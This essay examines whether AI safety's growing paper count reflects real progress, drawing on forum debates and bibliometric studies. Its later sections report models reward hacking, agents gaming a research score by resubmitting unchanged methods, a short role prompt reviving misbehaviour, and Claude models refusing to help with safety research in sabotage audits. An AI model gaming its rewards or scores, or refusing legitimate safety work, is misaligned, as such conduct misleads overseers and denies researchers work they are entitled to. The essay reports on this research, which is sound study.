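Corm (2026) made the complaint in *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, after working through more of the literature than most critics. He is a former quantitative trader who had spent about a month learning the field from scratch and couldn't find the papers he needed. He first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for safety papers and existing lists of them, and got about 350 papers. He then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and had Claude read, summarize and tag the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. With later additions, the database holds close to 4,000 papers.

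Corm thought most of the papers were "not substantive". He thought most authors are playing an academic game in which they publish something novel, collect citations and get a job that lets them continue, without needing to lower the risk of a catastrophe. He also thought language models are so complicated and poorly understood that researchers will never run out of interesting papers to write about them.

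Corm's judgment is an impression, since he didn't define "substantive" or count the papers that fell short. Claude scored every paper for novelty and applicability, but Corm advised readers not to rely much on the scores and didn't use them in his argument. Measuring the share of insubstantial papers would not take long. Two people who know the field could read 100 random papers, with the authors' names removed, and apply a definition agreed on beforehand. If they judged 60 of the 100 insubstantial, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%.

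The way Corm collected the papers also affects what he saw. A paper had to cite three others to be included, so the papers in his database are likely to be recent and to follow academic citation habits. Corm acknowledged that forum posts and other work outside arXiv were underrepresented, and commenters named several good sources he had missed. If academics write the weakest papers, as he suspects, the database makes the field look worse than it is. Corm has since made a first attempt at adding forum posts. Splitting one study into three papers would also distort the database, because the three usually cite the same earlier work and so would all be included and counted separately.

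One of Corm's smaller complaints is that some papers test models more than a year old and treat the results as current. This would be easy to check by comparing the models' release dates with the papers' dates, although some of the delay may come from peer review rather than the authors.

### Reasons to expect weak work

Another forum commenter expected much safety research to be poor, partly because a lot of science is poor. AI safety also has no settled methods yet, which makes good work hard to do and bad work hard to recognize. Journalists, advocates and policy groups spread striking results, which rewards hype, and many people in the field formed strong opinions before there was much evidence. The commenter was part of the field, knew some of the researchers, and suspected this would make anyone in that position too kind. The commenter also argued that people who believe making AI safe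 is much harder than making it capable should, to be consistent, expect more mistaken claims about safety.

These are good reasons to be careful before reading a paper, but they can't show how many papers are wrong. They are also reasons to expect mistaken papers, which may fail when somebody repeats the experiment. Corm's complaint is about trivial papers, and those may replicate perfectly. The commenter thought a culture of open criticism would help a little and expected some subfields to do better than others.

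A third commenter worried that in a fast-growing field without agreed standards, people can gain status by publishing quickly, inventing terms and using mathematics that impresses readers without proving anything useful. But the same commenter thought that most people who consider their field the most important in the world would not publish just to advance their careers if it drew attention away from better ideas. The same concern should also discourage splitting findings across papers, although a fellow who needs a job next month may find it easier to believe that part of a finding deserves its own paper.

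### Working where the light is

A paper can be correct and original and still address the wrong problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that most safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on and avoid the ones that will decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because it is too dark where he dropped them.

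Wentworth explains how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She learns why this is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob studies debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. He gets some small but tangible results. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it matters, so they keep paying him, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

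Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, and he refers readers to other posts for the argument that they aren't. A funder can therefore accept his account of the incentives without accepting his opinion of the field. The incentives resemble those behind paper counts. Bob has a paper, which he got without needing to split his findings, while Alice has none, even though she may have learned something that would save the next person months.

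Two commenters who know the field disagreed about how many researchers are like Bob, though both could be right about the people they had met. One had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. The other thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem, but said things might be very different in universities or at MATS.

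Some of the disagreement is about what an additional researcher should do. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a conference for theoretical work, as a rare exception. One of its organizers responded that blanket dismissals were silly, and that alarming demonstrations of what AI systems can do probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay. A theorist replied that such mainstream work is valuable, but that so many people now do it that one more person would help more by working on theory. This complaint is far narrower than Wentworth's. A funder could agree with it and move money toward theory while still valuing the existing papers.

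A commenter who shared Wentworth's worries complained that critics keep saying a paper ignores the hard part of the problem, often apparently without having read it, and seldom explain how the objection applies to the experiments. In this commenter's experience, researchers who got a detailed objection were often willing to change direction.

### Side results from a fellowship

A complaint about the Anthropic Fellows Program was easier to test because it named particular papers. A commenter thought two papers from a recent round were not about safety. One showed that language models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The other introduced a way to train models without labeled answers, which the commenter thought would mainly make them more capable. The second paper's tests were also less relevant to safety than they sounded. One benchmark has "truthful" in its name but mostly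 checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model can score higher by knowing more, without becoming more honest.

A defender of the program accepted that about one project in six had ended up outside safety and that another one in six served both safety and capabilities. This ratio seemed reasonable to the defender because research often turns into something unplanned. The defender asked whether fellows who had spent months on a safety project and found something interesting but unrelated should "just not publish". That would leave them with nothing to show for their time, and any safety observations from along the way would be lost. The paper on longer reasoning, for example, included a test of self-preservation, a tendency to avoid being shut down.

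The defender is right that the fellows should publish. An interesting result is still true if it is off topic, and hiding it would waste other people's time. But the need to have something to show at the end also tempts fellows to split a study, though nobody in the exchange accused them of doing so. That need is a reason to write a paper, but not a reason for a donor to count it as safety research. The program could list off-topic papers separately.

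### Krueger's case for publishing more

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, worried instead that some safety researchers publish too little. In *Publish or perish*, he described talking to safety researchers outside universities who didn't write up their work for machine learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger thought they were missing experts who could have helped. He also noted that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come to them, though he said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. Since nobody seemed to have a reason to publish, he concluded that funding should depend on "legible outputs".

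One commenter replied that researchers already had too much reason to produce such outputs, because grants, jobs and status reward visible signs of progress more than progress itself. Academics constantly complain that their colleagues oversell results, follow fashions and split findings into too many papers. The commenter thought that getting results into a conference would at least halve the research done on some projects, and that a clear blog post could reach machine learning researchers in far less time.

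Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, thought this calculation left out readers. Authors do all the work of writing a paper, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only themselves will publish too little. They can also overestimate their progress if no reviewer tells them that someone has already done the same research. This commenter recommended starting with an arXiv paper, which brings many of the benefits without the effort of going through review.

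Krueger was thinking of researchers who wrote almost nothing for outsiders, while the first commenter was thinking of researchers in a system where everyone already chases publications. Advice that helps one group could make things worse for the other.

The wording of Krueger's condition would also matter, since asking for one clear write-up of each project doesn't reward splitting findings across papers the way a publication count does. About two years after the post, a LessWrong reviewer saw "significant movement" toward what Krueger had recommended. If the reviewer was right, some of the papers that discouraged Corm may exist because people took this kind of advice.

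### The charge of insularity

Celia Ford made a broader version of Krueger's argument in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which covers AI. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Ford describes a community that trains its own researchers, raises money from a small circle of donors and publishes its own work on arXiv or LessWrong, which lets it work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told her that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

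Ford thinks the community's ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. Funders, researchers and company employees are often friends or partners, and a few ideas can come to dominate. She cites researchers who criticized studies of "scheming", which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They warned that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers making claims about scheming, and that people who already fear an outcome may read too much into ambiguous behavior. She also reports complaints that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent methods that language researchers already had. A paper on a reinvented method adds little knowledge, even if its authors believed the method was new and didn't split their findings across several papers.

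Ford describes peer review as slow, unpaid and so burdensome that some academics hand the job to ChatGPT, and she doesn't present it as a cure. At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, AI-written reviews were also more favorable to AI-written papers. Sending every forum post through the current review process could therefore add to reviewers' work without adding much scrutiny.

Several readers replied under the article on Transformer's site. One wrote that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, but MATS's own alumni survey suggests that only about a third do. A second reader thought the critique was a few years out of date, because programs now recruit far beyond their original community. This reader also doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. The number of safety papers at large conferences has grown steeply, which supports the second reader because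 it means much of the research now goes through outside review, though some influential circles may still avoid it.

A reader who runs a safety program mostly agreed with Ford. They thought the field had a start-up mindset and spent too little time checking its assumptions.

### Can a field make progress if most of its papers are poor?

Even if Corm is right that most safety papers have little value, the field could still be making progress. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, made this point in reply to Wentworth. Gao thought that at least 90% of NeurIPS papers were useless for building more general AI, yet AI had advanced alarmingly fast. On this view, bad incentives produce a lot of bad work in most fields, but a few people do good work anyway. A commenter under *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* similarly observed that a small number of papers get most of the citations and that the top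 people in a field have a disproportionate effect.

If a few papers account for nearly all of a field's value, the quality of a typical paper is almost no guide to the total value. But readers still have to find the good papers. In an invented example, a field produces 1,000 papers a year, 20 of them useful, and a reader has time to skim 300. The field then either doubles in size, with slightly lower average quality, or stays the same size but splits every study into three papers.

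| | Original field | Twice as many papers | Every study split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Useful studies | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Useful studies found by skimming 300 papers at random | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Useful studies found after a filter removes 80% of the useless papers | 20 | 21 | 9 |

(In the last column, the reader finds 6 useful slices without the filter and about 28 with it, and three slices equal one study.)

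A reader who picks papers at random is worse off after the field grows, even though the field does more useful work. A good filter removes this disadvantage. It helps much less when researchers split one study into several papers, because parts of a useful study pass the filter and the reader has to read three papers to learn what one could have explained.

People choose papers through citations, colleagues and social media, not at random. Corm found that his own database also worked well as a filter, and it helped him find suitable datasets when he started a project on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model. But AI is also making it easier to produce papers that others then have to filter. Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* reports that a coding agent given a few starting papers and a generic outline of the research process can produce a plausible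 submission in a few hours. NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026.

The organizers of *An Alignment Journal* want to help readers identify good work. They plan to publish each accepted paper with a short guide by a reviewer, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what its limits are. They admit that if they do this badly, the journal could make good work even harder to pick out.

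In reply to Gao, Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he worried that the most popular work in alignment was poor too. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide to quality in the rest of AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed a paper that later proved very important, on how performance improves with scale.

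Gao's comparison has a weakness. When a neglected idea makes AI more capable, people eventually notice because the product works better. They may not notice a neglected safety idea this way, since the failure it would prevent may not have happened yet. Safety researchers therefore depend more on judging the papers themselves, and Gao and Wentworth still judged them differently. Even Wentworth didn't think a high share of poor papers was enough to condemn a subfield. He thought that 90% of interpretability research was poor, but that the subfield could plausibly handle the core problems with about ten times as much time as humanity seems to have. He dismissed four other areas that Gao defended, including research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, because he thought the work in them would not help with systems much smarter than people.

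Weak papers can also have some value that readers never see. The commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in the field pointed out that newcomers are rarely useful at first, but some become useful later. A mediocre paper is worthwhile if writing it teaches them how to do research, though writing up the same study three times would teach them less.

### Who speaks up, and what surveys ask

These exchanges are a poor guide to what most safety researchers think. People with strong opinions write more posts, and provocative posts attract more readers. One reviewer guessed that Wentworth's post was popular because it was so provocative. The academics whom Corm accuses of playing a game mostly don't post on LessWrong, and nobody is likely to publicly defend having split a study. People who left the field in frustration are also missing.

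Interviews can have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) warns that its interviewees were not a representative sample and that all of them already thought, at least to some extent, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A handful of them thought that safety researchers spend too much time on theories of how their work will help, which is nearly the opposite of Corm's complaint.

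No survey seems to ask AI safety researchers about pressure to publish. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports their opinions on other subjects, such as slowing AI development. The alignment researchers it surveyed misjudged their colleagues' views, which is a reason to be careful when guessing why other people publish. They thought alignment research was unlikely to do much to speed up AI capabilities, but expected other alignment researchers to think it more likely. The sample was also uneven. One participant, who wasn't sure of qualifying as an alignment researcher, had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, whose funding was then in doubt, and was strongly motivated by the $40 donation that came with a response.

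Scientists in general report more pressure to publish. Lifeboat Foundation's *Pressure to publish is rising as research time shrinks*, a reposted news story, describes a survey in which about 68% of respondents said the pressure was greater than two or three years earlier, and only 45% agreed that they had enough time for research. The first question measures change, so a researcher who had always been under intense pressure could truthfully answer no. Neither question covers how researchers respond to the pressure. The Norwegian survey of research practices included a question about whether researchers had split results, and someone could put the same question to alumni of safety fellowships.

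## Does more output mean better work? Studies from other fields

Universities and governments counted papers long before AI safety fellowships existed. In a few countries, money depended on the count closely enough for researchers to study the effects.

### Paying universities by the paper

In 1995, the Australian government began funding universities partly according to how much they published, which they had been reporting since 1993. In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, Butler (2004) calculated that a refereed article earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002. An article in a leading journal earned no more than one in an obscure journal.

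Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database, into quartiles by how often researchers cited their papers. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28% in the most-cited quartile, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited.

The funding probably caused much of this. The formula did not apply to hospitals, government agencies or the national research organization CSIRO, and none of them showed a similar change. University output rose in every field. Staff numbers grew no faster than before, and newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers.

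It is much less clear whether the research got worse. In an earlier article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia's share of the world's papers rose by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and concluded that Australia had improved both its share of papers and their quality. They argued that if the funding affected quality at all, the effect was positive.

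The two sides disagree partly about timing. Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, recounts the criticism that Butler had examined too early a period, and Butler's reply that universities knew about the policy and responded before it took effect. The dates support the critics, because Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publication counts affected funding. Universities may well have anticipated the formula by a year or two, but that hardly explains a decline that began in 1988. Butler's 2003 article gives a broader cause, a growing culture of evaluation, which could have started earlier.

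They also used different measures. Butler attributed the decline to the journals Australians published in, while van den Besselaar and colleagues used citation data for individual articles. This difference matters because a good article can appear in a weak journal. Butler rejected the idea that low-impact journals necessarily contain low-quality papers, and noted that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, though the increase there was slower.

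The same growth in output can please somebody who wants more good papers and disappoint somebody who judges a country by its typical paper. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quartile of journals, and its output then grows at the rates Butler found. Its total rises from 400 papers to 598. The number in the better half of journals rises from 200 to 243, but their share of the total falls from 50% to 41%.

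*Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023) found a similar split in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions with more publications per researcher tended to have higher citation impact but a smaller share of papers in top journals. The paper also reports that Martin tried to reconcile the two sides in *When social scientists disagree* (2017) and thought Butler's critics had somewhat overstated what Butler claimed.

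Paying more for better journals might avoid the problem. Norway did this, and according to *Science of science* (2022), Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch found no fall in impact there and no shift toward weaker journals. But *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, a reply to their comparison of Norway with Australia, argues that their evidence contradicts the conclusion that Norway's system worked better.

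Purnell's main subject, Indonesia, offers a closer parallel to the choice between workshop papers and main-conference papers. Government guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed outlets but did not distinguish conference papers from journal articles, which usually take longer and are harder to get accepted. The share of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far above the global norm, and no other country in Southeast Asia showed the same pattern. Purnell thinks academics had probably found a quicker route to promotion. A safety funder that gives equal credit for any "peer-reviewed publication" likewise lets fellows earn that credit more quickly with workshop papers.

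Both sides agree that output rose in Australia, and this is the Australian result that carries over best to AI safety. The formula paid universities, not individual researchers, but researchers still published more, presumably because universities passed the pressure on. Fellowships could do the same to their fellows. AI safety also has few large funders, so a change in what one of them rewards could affect much of the field, as a national formula does. But a small group of grantmakers can also read some of the papers instead of relying on a formula. The dispute about quality carries over less well, because it depends on citations over many years, and none of these studies checked whether the extra Australian papers came from splitting studies that would once have been published as one paper.

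### Do prolific researchers produce more of the best papers?

Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016), in *Quantity and/or Quality?*, studied about 48,000 researchers in Sweden, using papers from 2008 to 2011 and citations up to 2014. They grouped the researchers by output and counted how many of each person's papers were among the roughly 3.5% most cited in their field. Both were also among the three critics of Butler's Australian work, so this study is not independent support for their side.

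| Papers in four years | Average top-cited papers, life and medical sciences | Average top-cited papers, computer science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3–4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5–8 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 9–16 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

In the life sciences, people who published more had more top-cited papers, both in total and as a share of their output. Across all fields, the most productive 6.3% of researchers contributed to 37% of all papers and 53% of the top 1% most cited. The correlation between a person's total papers and top-cited papers was 0.58, but it fell to 0.37 when each author received only a fraction of the credit for a shared paper.

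In computer science and mathematics, the group closest to AI safety, researchers with 9 to 16 papers had no more top-cited papers than those with 5 to 8. The additional papers may have been weak, or the study may have missed the best ones, because it mainly covers journals and machine learning researchers publish their best work at conferences. Sandström and van den Besselaar warn that the output they counted may not represent computer science well.

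Larivière and Costas (2016), in *How Many Is Too Many?*, used a far larger sample of researchers, 28 million whose first paper appeared between 1980 and 2013. They measured the share of each person's papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, excluding self-citations. By chance alone, that share would be 1%. Among medical and life scientists who started between 1981 and 1985, those with fewer than 10 papers generally fell below 1%, while those with more than 200 reached 2% to 3%. The share also rose with the number of papers in the other fields.

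The pattern was less encouraging for researchers who started between 2009 and 2013. In medicine and the life sciences, the share of top papers rose until people had published about 15 papers, then fell. In the natural sciences it kept rising. Larivière and Costas suggest that younger researchers without permanent jobs may feel unable to be selective, which would describe many safety fellows too. But the study counted citations only to the end of 2013, when some of these papers were just months old, and somebody who publishes 30 papers in five years is not a typical beginner. A fellow deciding whether to write one paper or three is also well below the 15 or so papers at which the share began to fall.

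### Why this correlation isn't evidence for splitting

People who publish a lot may also run a large laboratory, have more money, or be better at research. Larivière and Costas also point to cumulative advantage, in which well-known researchers attract citations and collaborators, and these lead to more papers and more citations. A fellow doesn't gain any of these advantages by dividing one study into three papers.

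The most useful test compares the same researcher's more and less productive years. *And, not or* (Michalska-Smith and Allesina, 2017) examined nearly 200,000 papers that more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences published between 1980 and 2006. In years when a scientist published more, their most-cited paper tended to have more citations and their least-cited paper tended to have fewer, while their average citations per paper stayed about the same.

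Michalska-Smith and Allesina then shuffled each scientist's citation counts at random among that scientist's papers. This removed any real connection between a busy year and good work, but almost exactly the same pattern appeared. A scientist who publishes eight papers in a year has eight chances to produce a highly cited paper or a rarely cited one. The small difference that remained was mostly in the opposite direction, with slightly fewer citations in busy years than chance would predict.

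If luck matters this much, researchers should complete more studies. Splitting one study into several papers doesn't give them more attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each study has a 5% chance of producing a top-cited paper. Ana completes ten studies and writes ten papers, so she can expect 0.5 top-cited papers. Ben completes two studies and writes two papers, so he can expect 0.1. Ben then splits each study into five papers to match Ana's count.

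If readers of a successful study cite only its best slice, Ben can still expect only 0.1 top-cited papers, now from ten papers. If they divide their citations among the five slices, he may have none. If they cite all five together, he can expect 0.5, the same as Ana, although he has done only a fifth as much research as she has. In a citation study, the two would then look equally productive. Splitting can therefore inflate the measure used to test whether more papers are better.

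Sandström and van den Besselaar conclude from their correlation that asking researchers for only their five or so best papers is counterproductive, because it disadvantages the most productive people. That is a fair objection if each paper reports a separate study. But asking for the best papers and reading them is one way for evaluators to tell Ana from Ben.

The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Bornmann and Daniel of 96 PhD projects in biomedicine, which Larivière and Costas describe. Projects that led to more papers received more citations in total. The study has the advantage of comparing projects instead of people, but a project may lead to more papers because it found more. Also, a later article that cites three papers from the same project adds three citations to the total. A better test would take projects of similar size and findings, have some authors write one paper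 and others several, and ask readers what they learned.

If splitting had become much more common, each researcher should be publishing more. Leibel found no such increase when credit for each paper was divided among its co-authors, and neither did two broader studies. *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) analyzed more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. Early-career researchers had their names on more papers in recent decades, but the increase disappeared after an adjustment for co-authors. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analyzed 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that output per author declined when co-authors shared the credit.

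These results make a large, general rise in splitting less likely, but they don't rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that authors increasingly add coauthors who contributed little. Each added name reduces every author's share of the credit, which could hide a rise in splitting. Studies may also take more work than they once did, so researchers could be completing fewer studies and getting more papers out of each.

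### Can a field have too many papers?

Even if every paper reports a separate study, readers may be unable to keep up. Chu and Evans made this argument in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which analyzed 90 million papers. One of their measures used citations to judge how far new papers penetrate a field, and it fell as research activity increased. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist summarizes their work as showing that progress does not keep pace with the amount of research and that established ideas become harder to challenge. The immunologist, who had worked in the field for more than fifty years, recognized the same problem in immunology.

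The explanation is plausible. A reader with a hundred new papers to get through may cite the famous ones and skip the rest, so a new idea needs luck to get attention. But citations are an indirect measure of progress. When a field doubles in size, each new paper competes with twice as many others, so the average paper would get a smaller share of attention even if researchers were just as open to new ideas. Large fields also tend to be older, and some of their established ideas may be hard to challenge because they are right.

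Machine learning fits this view poorly, as Leo Gao suggests in a reply to Wentworth. The number of conference papers in the field grew about tenfold in a decade, and progress was still rapid, though it might have been even faster with fewer papers.

AI safety is small compared with the fields this argument concerns, even though its conference papers have multiplied since 2020. Many of its researchers know each other and can ask a colleague what to read. The argument may apply more to AI safety's crowded subfields, and to newcomers who don't yet have colleagues to ask. A small field can also settle on a few ideas without publishing many papers, as complaints about AI safety's insularity suggest.

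### More papers and more shared code

Growth in machine learning has also coincided with better documentation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers 56,800 papers from five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). The researchers used language models to check for seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment, including code, data and hardware descriptions, and then checked 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

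They also estimated that the share of papers whose results other people could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much weaker, because they did not rerun any of the experiments. They used two success rates from an earlier study, in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of fifteen that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and about 27% shared only data, which gives 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or roughly 64%. The 86% rate comes from only seven papers, so it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

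The method also assumes that shared code is equally useful in every year and at every conference. Shared code often isn't useful at all. In an older test of 601 computer science papers that came with code, Collberg and Proebsting could run the code for only 48.3%.

Still, the increase in sharing is large, and it contradicts the idea that a field must become careless as it grows. It began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so the checklists can't fully explain it. The result should also apply to safety papers at these conferences, which follow the same rules and habits. It doesn't cover workshop papers, preprints or forum posts, where many fellows publish first.

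It also doesn't cover splitting. Three papers that share one study's code and data would count as three well-documented papers. Open code would at least make the overlap easier to find, since readers could see that all three papers link to the same experiments.

### What happens when researchers start using language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when researchers began to write with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To build a detector for AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choice with that of the originals. They counted a researcher as having adopted a language model from the first month in which the detector flagged one of their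 abstracts.

After that month, adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv than similar researchers who had not adopted, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The difference was largest for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, who Kusumegi and colleagues assumed were less likely to be native English speakers. Their output on bioRxiv rose by 89.3%. If much of the gain came from removing a language barrier, it would be good news and would have little to do with splitting findings.

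Part of the gain may not be real, however. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating adoption from a person's first flagged paper can create an apparent jump in output where nothing has changed. Someone who posts five papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged than someone who posts one. The months before the first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be months with few papers. When output then returns to normal, the change looks like growth.

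In the simplest version of their argument, each paper has a fixed chance of being flagged, and monthly output varies randomly around a constant average. If the chance is 30%, the month before the first flag has on average 30% fewer papers than usual. The return from 70% of normal to 100% then looks like a 43% increase.

Renault and colleagues tested this on real arXiv data. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave a rise in output of about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with a search for abstracts containing the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", which gave a rise of about 45%. Flagging papers at random gave a rise of 35%. When they ran the AI detector on a period before ChatGPT existed, output still seemed to rise by about 12% after "adoption".

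They claim only that this design can't show an effect of language models on output, not that there is none. The same flaw might also exaggerate the difference between groups, because researchers who rely more on AI for their English are more likely to be flagged, which creates a larger false jump. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link between language models and output against the criticism. Kusumegi and colleagues had already acknowledged that they could not establish cause and effect and that the adoption date might depend on productivity.

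Even if output really rose, researchers might have produced the extra papers by finishing old drafts, running more studies or splitting the ones they had. The arXiv results also exclude the main AI subfields, because Kusumegi and colleagues didn't want to confuse the effect of AI tools with the boom in AI research. Most technical safety papers belong to those subfields, so the 36.2% figure doesn't cover them.

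Their finding about quality doesn't depend on the adoption date. They measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI writing, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Sophisticated writing, once a weak sign of careful research, had become a warning sign in papers written with AI. This doesn't mean that researchers did worse work after they began using AI.

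Cunningham and colleagues also found that since 2023, abstracts have become harder to read and have used more promotional words, especially in fields with strong signs of AI writing, such as computer science. But their list of promotional words includes "robust" and "effective", which machine learning researchers also use in a technical sense.

Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024. Of their findings, this one applies most directly to AI safety, because safety researchers also submit to ICLR. A grantmaker who skims a fellow's abstracts can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of months of work.

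## Has AI safety advanced as its papers multiplied?

Studies of other fields mostly judge research by its citations. AI safety has a practical purpose, so people can also judge it by its effect on AI systems. One sign of progress would be that failures such as deception become rarer, even on tests that nobody used in training. Others would be a developer or government adopting a method, or other researchers replicating a result. Stronger evidence would be an outside reviewer concluding that a powerful model was safe to use because its safeguards worked. A model can also be safe because it is too weak to do much harm, but that isn't evidence of progress in safety research.

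### Methods that developers and governments took up

Inoculation prompting seems to have gone from research papers to the training of a commercial model within a few months. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model learns to trick the automatic checks that reward it during training instead of doing the task. A model that learns this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, perhaps because its earlier training text links cheating with other bad conduct. Developers therefore add a training instruction that asks for the cheating, such as telling the model that its only task is to make the grading script pass. Cheating then becomes a way of following instructions, and the model is less likely to generalize from it to other misconduct. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

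In October 2025, Tan and colleagues proposed the name in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers and colleagues published a paper with the same main title. Anthropic also credits concurrent work by Azarbal and colleagues, who used the idea to reduce reward hacking during reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to Intelligibberish's *Tell Your AI Cheating Is OK* (2026), Anthropic was adding the method to the training of its production Claude models by February 2026. In the experiments the article describes, the added instruction reduced other misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the models still hacked their rewards more than 99% of the time.

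Later tests found limits to inoculation. A model that Tan and colleagues had trained on insecure code with an inoculating instruction behaved normally under ordinary prompts, but a prompt as simple as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested a more realistic set of reward hacks and found no prompt that cleanly reduced misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts work better if they strongly bring out the unwanted trait during training, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that they often fail to bring it out.

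A developer can use each of these results, so several papers on one idea were worth having.

The UK AI Security Institute has built on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from 2025 that puts a model through simulated situations designed to provoke misbehavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the institute used it to test whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety-related research. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so the institute was probably using Petri within months of the tool's release. The Anthropic fellow's method, which now helps protect the company's deployed models, is another example of safety research being used in practice.

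These cases are good evidence that some papers have practical results, but because all of them are successes, they don't show how many other papers had none. Adoption means that somebody found a method worth using. A published comparison of Claude models trained with and without inoculation prompting would be better evidence of how much safer the method made them.

### Measuring failures instead of papers

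Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, judged research by whether it fixed alignment failures. They chose ten that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to devise ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Chen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

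The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has therefore closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. The mean falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept another test hidden from the agents to see whether the fix carried over to it.

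For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model on the hidden test. The methods that the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untreated models in almost all of Petri's audits. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper with an abstract, a motivation, at least five references and a full description of the method. The paper contained no results, because Chen and colleagues wanted to prevent the agents from inventing a justification afterwards. The project generated 1,601 of these papers, more than the 1,282 safety papers that ten large conferences accepted in 2025, but Chen and colleagues reported them all in one paper. Many were similar, and 98% of those on sycophancy used the same basic training method.

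Chen and colleagues also found that agents tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. Authors who keep resubmitting a weak paper to noisy reviewers benefit from the same kind of luck.

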